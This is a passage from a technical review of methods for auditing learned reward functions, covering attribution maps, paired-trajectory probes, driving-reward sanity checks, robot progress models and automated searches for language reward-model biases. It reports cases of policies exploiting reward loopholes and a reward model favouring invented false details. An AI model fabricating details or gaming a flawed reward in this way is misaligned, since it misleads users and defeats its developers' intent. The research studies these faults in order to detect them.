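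A later theorem gives a reason to distrust some of the more elaborate maps. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that take the difference between a model's output and its average output on some baseline, and divide all of it among the features. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which uses Shapley values, both do this. To see the problem, suppose that a reward depends only on speed, and is 0 at rest and 1 at the current speed. With rest as the baseline, speed gets a share of 1 whether the reward is still rising with speed or has passed its peak and is falling.

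Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for neural networks of reasonable size, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature will raise the output. The plain gradient is more reliable for very small changes. For larger changes, they recommend evaluating the model many times on altered inputs. An auditor who already has a specific question therefore has little reason to start with a map.

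Newer work hasn't removed the problem. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps in this field as mainly an exploratory tool. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that nobody knows how a deep network really works inside, so there is nothing to check a saliency map against. They built a differentiable version of the Atari console that exactly matched a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test explanation methods on a complex system they fully understand. A method that passed would deserve more trust, though its map of a particular reward network could still be wrong.

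### Comparing short stretches of behavior

Changing an object or a patch of pixels affects one transition, but a strategy consists of many. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, therefore alter behavior. Each explanation shows two partial trajectories that start in the same state, with the average reward per step for each. In their illustration, a car that drives straight receives +4 and a car that swerves receives +2. A user might guess that the reward penalizes swerving or getting close to the other lane.

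A search program chooses the pairs. It rates each candidate on six criteria, drawn from psychology and from research on explaining AI systems, and combines the ratings in a weighted sum. Wehner and colleagues tried 30 random sets of weights, and the table gives the set that produced the most informative pairs.

| Criterion | What earns a high rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference in average reward | 0.98 |
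| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and surroundings | 0.98 |
| Diversity | Little resemblance to earlier pairs | 0.58 |
| State importance | A starting state where the policy strongly favors some actions | 0.53 |
| Realisticness | A high average reward for the altered trajectory compared with the original | 0.30 |
| Sparsity | Short trajectories | 0.85 |

The search is a version of Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from a state in the original trajectory, it builds a tree of possible action sequences, with stopping as one of the options. In each round it picks a promising branch, extends it by one action and then takes random actions until the trajectory ends. It rates the resulting pair and updates its estimates for the branches that led there. After ten rounds it commits to the best action and starts again from the next state. It repeats this process from every state in the original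 trajectory and keeps the best pair. To save time, it ignores actions that the trained policy takes with a probability of 0.003 or less.

Wehner and colleagues tested the explanations in a gridworld of a burning building, where an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and fight the fire. They learned a reward from expert demonstrations and generated 800 pairs to explain it. They then trained a neural network, in place of a human reader, to predict average rewards and the differences between them from the pairs. The network received 46 hand-made features of each partial trajectory, such as the average distance to the nearest person in danger.

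On new pairs, the network's predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real values, which accounts for only 36 percent of the variation. Wehner and colleagues suggest that the network had too few examples, the features left out information, or the pairs covered too few situations. The learned reward was also noisy and often scored similar situations differently. The tree search produced more informative pairs than a simpler method that deviates from the original trajectory and then follows the policy, and both did much better than random pairs. These results come from one reward function in one gridworld, and nobody has shown that people would learn from the same pairs.

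### How a short segment hides the payoff

These pairs would be a poor way to look for excluded strategies even if people could read them perfectly. The trajectories from the tree search averaged 2.76 steps, less than 4 percent of an episode. A detour reduces reward at the start and increases it at the end. The table shows what happens in the corridor when an auditor compares average rewards over only the first few steps.

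| Steps compared | Detour, b = 0.2 | Always right, b = 0.2 | Detour, b = 0.3 | Always right, b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

Up to the fifth step, the detour looks worse under both rewards. Only the complete episode shows that the detour is worth taking at b = 0.2 but not at b = 0.3.

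Average rewards can mislead even over complete trajectories if the lengths differ. Under Mountain Car's true reward of −1 per step, a car that reaches the flag in 120 steps and a car that fails for 200 steps both average −1, although their totals are −120 and −200. Wehner and colleagues use averages so that length won't bias the comparison, but in Mountain Car the reward measures only length.

The search may also never generate the detour. If a reward rules out a strategy, a policy trained well on that reward will almost never take the strategy's first step, so the cutoff of 0.003 is likely to remove it from the tree. Realisticness penalizes a detour for its low early rewards, and sparsity penalizes showing enough steps to reach its benefit. These choices are reasonable for the method's purpose, which is to explain what a reward usually favors.

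### Pairing the strategy with a rival

An auditor who wants to test for exclusion can choose the pair deliberately:

1. Write out a complete trajectory that carries out the necessary strategy, by hand, from a demonstration or with a planning program.
2. Write the nearest trajectory that leaves the strategy out, with the same starting state and time limit.
3. Add up the learned reward over each whole trajectory, using the discount factor and the ending rule from training.
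4. Turn one trajectory into the other by changing one feature at a time, and see which changes account for the difference.

In the corridor with b = 0.3 and G = 1, the rival to the trip for the key is pressing right every time.

| Trajectory | Change from the row above | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Right six times | – | 1.8 |
| Left once, right five times | One press to the left | 1.2 |
| Left twice, right four times, no key in cell 0 | Another press to the left | 0.6 |
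| Left twice, right four times, key in cell 0 | The agent finds the key and reaches the goal | 1.6 |

The rival scores 0.2 higher because, as the rows in between show, each press to the left lowers the score by 0.6 and reaching the goal adds only 1. The auditor can learn this using only total scores, without knowing b or G. The only artificial input the auditor has to construct is one run with the key removed from cell 0.

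The rival trajectory compared with the working plan has to leave out the whole detour. Pressing left once and then right five times differs from that plan by only one press, but it loses by 1.2 to 1.6. An auditor who tested only this rival would pass a reward that rules out the only plan that works.

A search program can help to find the rival. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains policies by looking for a similar trajectory τ′ with a higher return than the observed one, τ. It minimizes

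D(τ, τ′) + (G(τ) − G(τ′)) / λ

where D is the distance between the two action sequences, G(τ) is the return of a trajectory and λ sets how much a higher return counts. An auditor could start this search from the working plan, using returns under the learned reward. If D is the number of changed presses, pressing right every time has a distance of 2 and a gain of 0.2, so the search prefers it to the working plan only if λ is below 0.1. It would be wise to try several values.

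Comparing one pair of trajectories doesn't show whether the reward excludes the strategy, unless the auditor knows that each is the highest-scoring trajectory of its kind. The corridor has only one working plan, but in Mountain Car there are many ways to reach the flag, and a clumsy demonstration may score lower than a rival that a more skillful one would outscore. Even if the demonstration outscores one rival, another may still score higher.

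When outcomes depend partly on chance, the auditor has to compare average returns over many runs. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. In a single comparison, the safe drive beats staying parked. A car that crashes on one trip in ten still averages 4 by driving, but one that crashes on more than one trip in six has a negative average, so the reward rules out driving for that car.

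The same paper turns such comparisons into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which measures how well the returns under a reward function match a person's rankings of the same trajectories. Without ties, it is the number of pairs ranked the same way minus the number ranked differently, divided by the total. Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping never changes the ranking by returns if the trajectories share the same distribution of starting states, which is one reason to start both trajectories in a pair from the same state. A reward function can score high and still rule out a necessary strategy. If the two rankings agree on 19 pairs out of 20, the score is 0.9, even if the remaining pair is the one that tests that strategy.

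People seem to need some help interpreting paired returns. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward function for landing a simulated spacecraft. All of them could see the return of both trajectories in every pair, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the rewards those six designed landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts, compared with 20 percent for the other five designers (p = 0.042). With such small groups, the size of this difference is very uncertain.

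### When the auditor doesn't know the strategy

The main weakness of the paired probe is that somebody has to know the necessary strategy to write it down. An auditor who thought the car in Mountain Car could drive straight up the hill would quickly learn otherwise by running a simulator. Without a simulator, the auditor may share the mistake of the people who judged the clips and never think to test a trajectory in which the car reverses.

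If a program can check whether a trajectory completes the task, it can search for successful ones without using the learned reward. The auditor can then score those trajectories with the learned reward. In the corridor, the program only has to try 64 sequences of presses. This won't work when only people can recognize success, which is when engineers most need learned rewards.

The auditor also has to think of the right alternative behavior to compare with the intended one. Tien and colleagues found that the reward for the reaching arm correctly scored reaching the target above merely folding up, so comparing those two behaviors did not reveal that the reward would favor folding up and spinning.

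Some methods for collecting training data could suggest more rivals. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) fits a model of the environment and uses it to generate trajectories that would be unlikely to occur in training, so that people can judge them. Where the learned policy departs from an expert's route, *CREStE* (2025), a system for robot navigation, generates other routes with the same start and goal. It has an operator mark the ones that show unwanted behavior, then retrains the reward on those labels. The working route in *CREStE* comes from the expert, so if no expert has demonstrated the necessary strategy, the auditor has nothing to compare the rivals with.

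## Checking rewards for driving and robots

There are too many possible camera images of a street or a robot's workbench to show their rewards in a heatmap or an action-preference map. An auditor can still add up the reward over whole trajectories, and in driving, a few roughly sketched trajectories were enough to expose serious faults. For robot arms, the reward is often a neural network that scores video, and researchers mostly test it on labeled recordings.

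### Eight checks on driving rewards

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks and applies them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. It examines ten of the papers in detail, usually with help from their authors. Engineers had written the rewards in these ten papers by hand, so the results don't apply directly to learned rewards.

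| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Reward for how to drive, not for outcomes | 13 of 19 papers used shaping |
| Preference order | A ranking that people would clearly reject | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Indifference points | Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 tolerated more crashes than a drunk teenager causes |
| Learnable loopholes | A trained policy that exploits the reward | One paper's race car always kept to the track's center |
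| Missing outcomes | No term for passenger comfort, for example | No count |
| Redundant terms | Two terms that measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Tuning the reward until agents behave well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | No discount factor or ending rule, for example | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning. Two checks cover only nine of the ten rewards because collisions were apparently impossible in the tenth task.

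For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway along its route with a car that never leaves its parking spot. The original reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 for each meter of progress and subtracts 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometer route, the crash earns about 501, staying parked earns 0, and arriving safely earns 1,003.

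This ranking is plainly wrong, but it doesn't change the best policy when a safe trip is possible, because arriving still earns the most. But if the road is so icy that every attempt ends in a crash halfway, the only acceptable choice is to stay parked, and this reward rules that out.

### A lane penalty that rules out overtaking

Shaping terms can rule out ordinary maneuvers. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

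Whether a penalty rules out a maneuver can depend on the discount factor. One example is the reward for CIRL, a self-driving system from 2018. At every step of 0.1 seconds, the car earns its speed in kilometers per hour, up to a limit, and loses 100 if it overlaps the oncoming lane. Suppose a broken-down truck blocks the road, and passing it takes three seconds in the oncoming lane at 30 km/h. Waiting behind the truck earns 0, while each of the 30 passing steps earns 30 − 100 = −70, for a total of −2,100. Driving on at 60 km/h then earns 36 per meter, so without discounting, passing earns more than waiting if at least 59 meters of road remain.

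CIRL used a discount factor of 0.9 per step. The passing steps are then worth

−70 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) / 0.1 ≈ −670

and all later driving, however long the road, adds at most

0.9³⁰ × 60 / 0.1 ≈ 25.

Under the discounted reward, the best policy waits behind the truck forever. Passing at 60 km/h would not change this. Knox and colleagues calculated returns without discounting because they regard the discount factor in these papers as an aid to learning, not part of the task. An auditor who wants to predict the trained car's behavior has to include discounting.

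### An indifference point worked through

Two of the nine rewards ranked staying parked above crashing. To see how much risk they accept, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

One of the two comes from a 2018 system for crossing intersections. It gives −0.01 per step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Staying put until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and earns −1. A successful crossing takes 20 steps and earns 0.8. A crash halfway comes after 10 steps and earns −10.1. Solving for p gives

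p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) ≈ 0.835

so this reward favors setting off even if the car crashes on 16 percent of its attempts. The crossing is about 20 meters long, which makes the indifference point one collision every 0.11 km. The other reward has p ≈ 0.96, or about one collision per kilometer. Even that reward would approve of a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States.

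A low collision penalty can make reckless driving optimal even when a safer way of driving exists. At the intersection, waiting one more second reduces the reward by 0.05, and a crash earns 10.9 less than a success. Waiting raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a crash by more than about 0.46 percentage points. If a one-second look prevents one crash in 300 crossings, it lowers that chance by only about 0.33 points, so the optimal policy under this reward is to cross without looking.

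Raising the collision penalty is the obvious fix, but it can make the car harder to train. The penalty would have to be roughly 180,000 to match the drunk teenager's rate of one collision per 2,000 km or so. A car that still crashes once in 1,000 crossings would then average about −179 by driving and −1 by staying put, so it could easily learn never to set off. A car that crosses safely would still earn the most, so the problem is in getting the car to learn to do that. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a competent policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

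### Applying the checks to learned rewards

Knox and colleagues say that their checks could partially evaluate learned rewards, though they didn't try this. The checks that compare preferences and indifference points need only the total score of each trajectory, so both apply directly to learned rewards. An auditor would have to use probes to find a neural network's shaping terms or missing outcomes, because they can't be read directly from the network.

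As described earlier, a learned reward may include an undetermined constant per step. This constant matters here because the three trajectories differ greatly in length. The table shows how adding a constant to every step until the episode ends affects the intersection reward.

| Constant per step | Crash (10 steps) | Stay put (100 steps) | Cross safely (20 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | −11.2 | −12.0 | −1.4 |
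| 0 | −10.1 | −1.0 | 0.8 |
| +0.03 | −9.8 | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A guaranteed crash scores higher than staying put with −0.11, while with +0.03 never setting off scores higher than even a perfect crossing, so the reward rules out driving. An auditor therefore has to score whole episodes at their real lengths.

### Progress scores and the assumption of steady advance

For many robot-arm tasks, nobody has a formula like the ones above. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys models that estimate how far a task has advanced, usually from video and a written instruction. A signal that arrives only on success doesn't show which of the robot's earlier actions helped.

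The cheapest way to get training labels is from the clock. If a successful demonstration starts at t₀ and finishes at t_S, the label at time t is

y = (t − t₀) / (t_S − t₀)

Suppose the robot loses its grip 16 seconds into a 40-second demonstration and recovers by second 24. The label still rises from 0.4 to 0.6 during those eight seconds. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) notes that real demonstrations often contain such hesitations and repeated attempts, and argues that treating them as steady progress produces inaccurate values.

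Sometimes a robot has to undo progress, such as by letting go of a badly held part, moving an obstacle or opening a wrong fold. According to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a reward model's score for such a step depends on how the model measures progress. A model that measures visual distance from the goal may count backing away to regrasp a part as lost progress. One trained on progress labels based on elapsed time may credit the same move whether or not it helps. A model that first writes out the remaining steps can credit the move if it is one of those steps.

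Clock labels should therefore do little harm if every demonstration contains the same detour at about the same point. An improvised regrasp is more likely to score badly, because an open gripper beside the part looks like an early frame. *ProgressCompass* (2026) found a related problem in five progress models, which gave nearly the same value to each of eight button presses. Telling the models where they were in the task cut their error by about four fifths.

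Some developers teach models about setbacks by adding video played backward, with labels that fall as the clip plays. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed clips can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes. Training on these clips might also lead a model to penalize necessary retreats, since a gripper backing away from a part looks much like an approach played backward, but this is an inference that none of these studies tested.

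### When a false dip rules out regrasping

A robot may still regrasp a part even if the model scores regrasping as lost progress. Suppose a robot holds a part badly, at a progress score of 0.6, with 20 steps left. If it keeps its grip, it stays at 0.6 and fails. If it lets go, it spends ten steps at 0.3 and five at 0.8, then finishes the task on the sixteenth step at 1.0, which ends the episode. The table compares the returns for three ways of turning the score into a reward.

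| Reward at each step | Keep grip, γ = 1 | Regrasp, γ = 1 | Keep grip, γ = 0.9 | Regrasp, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The score itself | 12.0 | 8.0 | 5.27 | 3.30 |
| Change in the score | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Shaping, plus 1 for success | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.60 | −0.39 |

If the reward is the score itself, keeping the bad grip earns more reward than regrasping, with or without discounting. If the reward is the change in score, the dip in score rules out regrasping only when the robot discounts future rewards. Potential-based shaping with a potential of zero at the end of the episode never rules out regrasping, however wrong the dip is.

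*Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses its progress model in this safe way, for shaping. In its training labels, a frame in which the robot has lost an established grasp must score lower than the frames before the loss and after the recovery. A deliberate release would probably get the same low score, since it looks much the same. With shaping, this would at worst slow learning.

The same dip can do more damage when a reward model is used as a monitor. *Robometer* (2026), a general robot reward model, can flag a failure when its predicted progress falls or stalls within a short window. If an operator stopped the robot at every such flag, a false dip could end a necessary regrasp before it could help, regardless of which reward was used to train the robot.

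### What the robot benchmarks measured

Developers often test a progress model by checking whether its scores rise over time on successful videos. This test can't distinguish progress from elapsed time. Liang and colleagues confirmed this with a control that ignored the video, reported the elapsed time, and got a correlation of 1.

For a harder test, the researchers collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with natural failures, retries and recoveries. Annotators marked when each condition of a task was met or lost. The researchers then tested whether 27 reward models could tell progress on a task from setbacks. About nine in ten changes in the state of a task were progress.

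The table shows a selection. RoboReward rates task completion on a five-point scale. GVL prompts a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to estimate progress in shuffled frames. TOPReward uses the probability that such a model answers "true" when asked whether the task is complete. VLAC-Cut was trained on executions that included failures and recoveries. GPT-6.1 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, was shown the frames in order.

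| Model | Correlation with time | Real falls detected | Predicted falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock only | 1.00 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.81 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer 4B | 0.83 | 26% | 18% |
| GVL | 0.79 | 42% | 17% |
| TOPReward | 0.38 | 50% | 11% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 27% | 28% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 24% | 74% |

The last column matters most for excluded strategies. Most falls that the specialized models reported came while the task was advancing, and the median specialized model reported a fall on a quarter of the real advances. Some of these false falls may have been necessary retreats, but the benchmark doesn't count retreats separately, so the falls could equally well be noise.

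*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a direct test. Its benchmark has 2,792 test recordings of 35 two-armed tasks, some of which branch after the same kind of error. In one branch the robot carries on, in another it corrects the error, and in a third it tries to correct it and fails. A model gets credit for the successful branch only if its score falls at the error, rises during the attempt and keeps rising once the outcome is visible, so a model that treats the corrective movement as a further loss gets no credit.

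Models did far worse on failure and recovery than on tracking progress. Flora, the best model that had seen no examples of the tasks, scored 81.4 on progress and 15.6 on failure and recovery. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 90.0 and 12.8, and several models scored below zero on failure and recovery. But the low scores also reflect missed errors and failed corrections, so they don't measure how often a model penalized a useful retreat.

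None of these benchmarks isolates the backward steps that a correct plan requires from repairs after an accident. The claim that progress models can exclude such required steps is therefore an inference from how the models are built and how often their progress estimates fall when they shouldn't.

### Training on stages and real setbacks

If designers know about a necessary detour in advance, they can make it a stage with its own share of the progress. *SARM* (2025) estimates progress within labeled stages of a long task, and *SARM2* (2026) extends the idea to many tasks by sorting each segment into one of 22 action classes. In one of Wang and colleagues' tasks, a robot turns a parcel over to expose its label before pushing it away. Turning counts as progress because it is a labeled stage, but an unplanned regrasp would have no stage of its own.

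Wang and colleagues also labeled real mistakes frame by frame, in 263 of 3,156 recordings. Their training target falls during a mistake, such as an empty grasp, and rises again as soon as the mistake ends, so the recovery earns credit. They trained their own model and SARM on these targets. On the task with more mistakes, the two models had similar average errors, at 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points, and SARM ordered the frames slightly better. They didn't train a version without the mistake labels or train any robot on the scores, so it's unknown whether the labels help with regrasping.

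After 30 minutes of practice on three insertion tasks, robots that Nie and colleagues trained with their model succeeded 60.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.8 percent using Robometer and 23.3 percent with a reward only for success. Because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, the gain over the success-only reward must come from faster learning, so it isn't evidence that the success-only reward ruled out any strategy.

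*RoboLongR* (2026) uses final outcomes to correct the reward, revising it when failures repeatedly score highly. This should help when a robot earns reward for keeping a bad grip. It would help less if the only fault were a low score for regrasping, because a robot that never regrasps produces no successful examples of it to learn from.

Good benchmark results can still be informative. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 models and found that more accurate rewards led to better robot policies, both in simulation and on real robots, but it left long, multi-stage tasks to future work. Liang and colleagues found that RoboReward was among the best models at identifying completed attempts, although it missed nearly all falls along the way. An auditor could reasonably accept it for filtering recordings, but not for training a robot on its step-by-step scores.

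### Which inspection methods still work

An auditor can plot the score over time for one recording instead of using a heatmap. Liang and colleagues did this for a robot that knocked over a bookshelf 19.6 seconds into a task. Five of nine models lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended higher than before. Such a curve can reveal a false dip, but it doesn't show whether the dip rules out any strategy.

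Driving and robotics have no good replacement for action-preference maps. The closest substitute is to record several continuations from the same situation and compare their returns, but this tests only the continuations that someone thought to record.

Counterfactual probes carry over best to driving and robots. Liu and colleagues keep a video fixed and change the object or placement requested in the instruction, to test whether the score changes with the task. Liang and colleagues keep the execution fixed and switch to a camera that hides the decisive moment. No model they tested could output a signal that the evidence was insufficient for a judgment.

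An auditor could use the paired trajectories described earlier to test whether a learned reward rules out regrasping. A human operator would start every run from the same bad grip, recording one in which the robot lets go and succeeds and several in which it holds on and fails. The branching recordings in *RoboValue* are close to this design, but they all begin with an accident.

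## Searching language reward models for biases

An auditor can't plot a reward over all possible texts or solve for the best reply, so researchers have adapted the earlier inspection methods for reward models that score text. They score a complete list of very short replies instead of plotting a heatmap, and they rewrite replies instead of altering images. In some newer methods, a language model describes what the reward model favors. Most of these methods look for behaviors that score too high, but a reward rules out a necessary strategy by scoring it too low.

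### Scoring every one-word reply

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If a reply can be only one token long, an auditor can score every possible reply. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten open-source reward models. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Meta's Llama 3 have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma have about 256,000, including emoji and scraps of code.

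The rankings differed greatly, even between models from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to words like "love," "felicity" and "wonder," while its Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals." Christian and colleagues think this probably came from the training data, where such words appear disproportionately in the rejected replies.

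They also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. On average, a model and the visitors put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order, while two models agreed on about 78 percent. "Universe" came first for the visitors and 320th on average for the models. "Black people" came about 203rd for the visitors and 6,591st for the models. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not. Agreement was weaker among the items people ranked lowest than among those they ranked highest. The low end of a reward model's ranking, where an undervalued behavior would appear, may therefore be less reliable.

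Some replies, including noncommittal ones such as "depends," scored well for both "greatest" and "worst," so asking for the worst thing ever did not simply reverse the ranking. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After adjusting for how positive or negative each word was, Christian and colleagues still found this effect in five of the ten models for "greatest" and eight for "worst."

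Part of a reward model's ranking comes from the language model it is built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Llama favored words related to agency, while those built on Gemma favored words related to communion, or connection with others. The difference remained when they trained both kinds on the same preference data in the same way. An auditor who checked only the preference data would therefore miss this source of bias.

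### Why the sweep stops at one token

Scoring every possible reply becomes impossible almost immediately as replies get longer. The table is based on a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a reward model that scores a thousand replies per second.

| Tokens in the reply | Possible replies | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128,000 | 2 minutes |
| 2 | 16.4 billion | 190 days |
| 3 | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ | 66,000 years |
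| 6 | 4.4 × 10³⁰ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ years |

A question such as "Which city do you mean?" takes about six tokens. A sweep can therefore show how a reward model scores the word "depends," but not how it scores asking the user for missing information.

To search longer replies, Christian and colleagues used an optimizer called Greedy Coordinate Gradient. It starts from a string of tokens, uses the gradient of the reward to suggest replacements, and repeatedly swaps tokens to raise or lower the score. Like a solver applied to an action-preference map, it searches for the best reply, but it isn't guaranteed to find it. Many of the top-scoring strings were ungrammatical, and emoji were common. One three-token string, the word "LIFE" with some formatting marks, scored 9.4 on a model whose best single token scored about 4.6.

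A language model would rarely write these high-scoring strings, so the penalty for departing from a reference model can keep them rare. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear how the patterns they found interact with this penalty during training. Their sweep covers the reward on one prompt completely, but mostly for replies that no trained model would give.

### Rewriting a reply to change one trait

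To test realistic replies, an auditor can have a language model rewrite a reply to add or remove one trait, then compare the reward model's scores for the two versions. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues did this with a list of traits written in advance in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*.

A rewrite usually changes more than the chosen trait. A language model asked to make a reply more cheerful may also fix its punctuation, and the reward model may respond to the punctuation instead. *RATE* corrects for this by rewriting twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it, and comparing the two rewritten versions. Both versions carry the side effects of rewriting, so these effects tend to cancel.

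A list written in advance can contain only biases that somebody has already thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, have a language model suggest the traits instead. They define a trait A as a bias if it meets two conditions:

R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5

For a trait A, R(A) is the average reward of replies with the trait minus the average reward of matching replies without it. J(A) is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the reply with the trait, counting a tie as half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, served as the judge in place of people. A bias is a trait that raises the average reward even though the judge more often prefers the reply without it.

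The search works as follows:

1. A language model writes user prompts on one topic, such as requests for the assistant's opinion of a politician. Wang and colleagues used 20 topics.
2. Several other language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads the answers with their scores and suggests traits that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention biases, which could lead it to repeat well-known ones.
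4. For each trait, another model makes two minimal rewrites of the same answer, one with the trait and one without. The reward model and the judge then compare them.
5. The program keeps the traits with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A). A language model suggests variations on these, and the program returns to step 4.
6. The survivors face new prompts and three rewriting models from different companies, which makes it less likely that the quirks of a single rewriter explain the result.

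Wang and colleagues compared one round of many suggestions with several rounds with fewer suggestions each. The version with the most rounds did best, but they ran each version only once.

### What the search found

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which led a standard reward model benchmark at the time. The search found 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics. On a final set of unseen prompts, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

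The strangest finding was that the reward model often gave higher scores to replies with three spaces between words. The table shows how the search arrived at this trait on political questions.

| Round | Trait | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps than normal | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces in place of one | 0.41 | 0.03 |

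The first suggestion came from one sampled answer that happened to contain a typo. The reward model gave lower scores to answers with typos, so the search would have dropped the idea if it had stopped after one round of testing. Only later variations on the idea revealed a bias.

A more serious bias appeared in replies to questions about events that never happened. The search first suggested that the reward model might favor a short, unsourced quotation from a named official. Wang and colleagues then broadened this trait by hand to cover specific but false details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, although the judge preferred the reply with false details in only 16 percent of pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 2.52 corresponds to a predicted 93 percent chance that people would choose the reply with false details.

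These two biases would affect a trained model very differently. The formula given earlier for the best policy implies that, with β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a trait by exp(4.1), or about 60. A language model that originally wrote triple spaces in one reply in a million would then do so in about one in 17,000. An advantage of 2.52 multiplies the odds by nearly 90 billion, so a model that originally invented details in 1 percent of its replies to such questions would do so almost every time. Training may stop well short of this optimum, but Wang and colleagues make the same general point, that a language model may never learn a bias toward text it is very unlikely to write.

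The second bias, a bonus for invented details, also penalizes replies without them, including an honest statement that the event can't be found, because only differences in reward affect the policy. A search for traits that score too high can therefore reveal a needed behavior that scores too low, if the two are direct alternatives.

### What the search can miss

Wang and colleagues tested whether the first round of suggestions misses real biases by planting some. They chose three traits that a simple program can detect: opening with a word like "Sure," using section headers, and using lists. They added a fixed bonus to an ordinary reward model's score whenever a reply had the trait. A second copy of the model, standing in for the judge, subtracted the same amount. They added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects a reward.

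The language model often suggested the planted trait even when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The number of sampled replies with the trait mattered more. The success rate was highest when only some of them had it, and fell when nearly all or nearly none did. With only ten runs per setting, these rates are rough. Later rounds can still reach traits that the samples lack, as they did with triple spaces.

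This is a particular problem for an auditor looking for a missing behavior. If none of the sampled replies asks the user a question, the language model has no scored questions to learn from. The rewriting rules are also an obstacle, because Wang and colleagues discourage traits that would require major changes to a reply, in order to keep the pairs closely matched. Replacing an answer with a question changes nearly all of the reply, so the search would tend to avoid "answers without asking," even if that trait met both conditions for a bias.

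The biases an audit finds also depend on the prompts it uses. On a broad mixture of prompts, Skywork-V2-8B favored only bold text among seven kinds of formatting, but on requests for how-to guides it also strongly favored lists. An average over many kinds of prompts can therefore hide a bias that matters for one kind.

A search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for surface features that predict which reply in a dataset people preferred. On the precise instruction-following part of a reward-model benchmark, none of its 95 candidate features significantly predicted preference. This result alone couldn't show whether the data had no such features or had some that the search couldn't express.

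### Training a model to explain the scores

Wang and colleagues search for biases across many prompts. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead train a language model to explain why one particular reply scored higher than another. Each explanation names a trait, which they test with two rewrites. Adding the trait to the lower-scoring reply should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring reply should lower that reply's score. They then train the explainer to prefer explanations that pass both tests.

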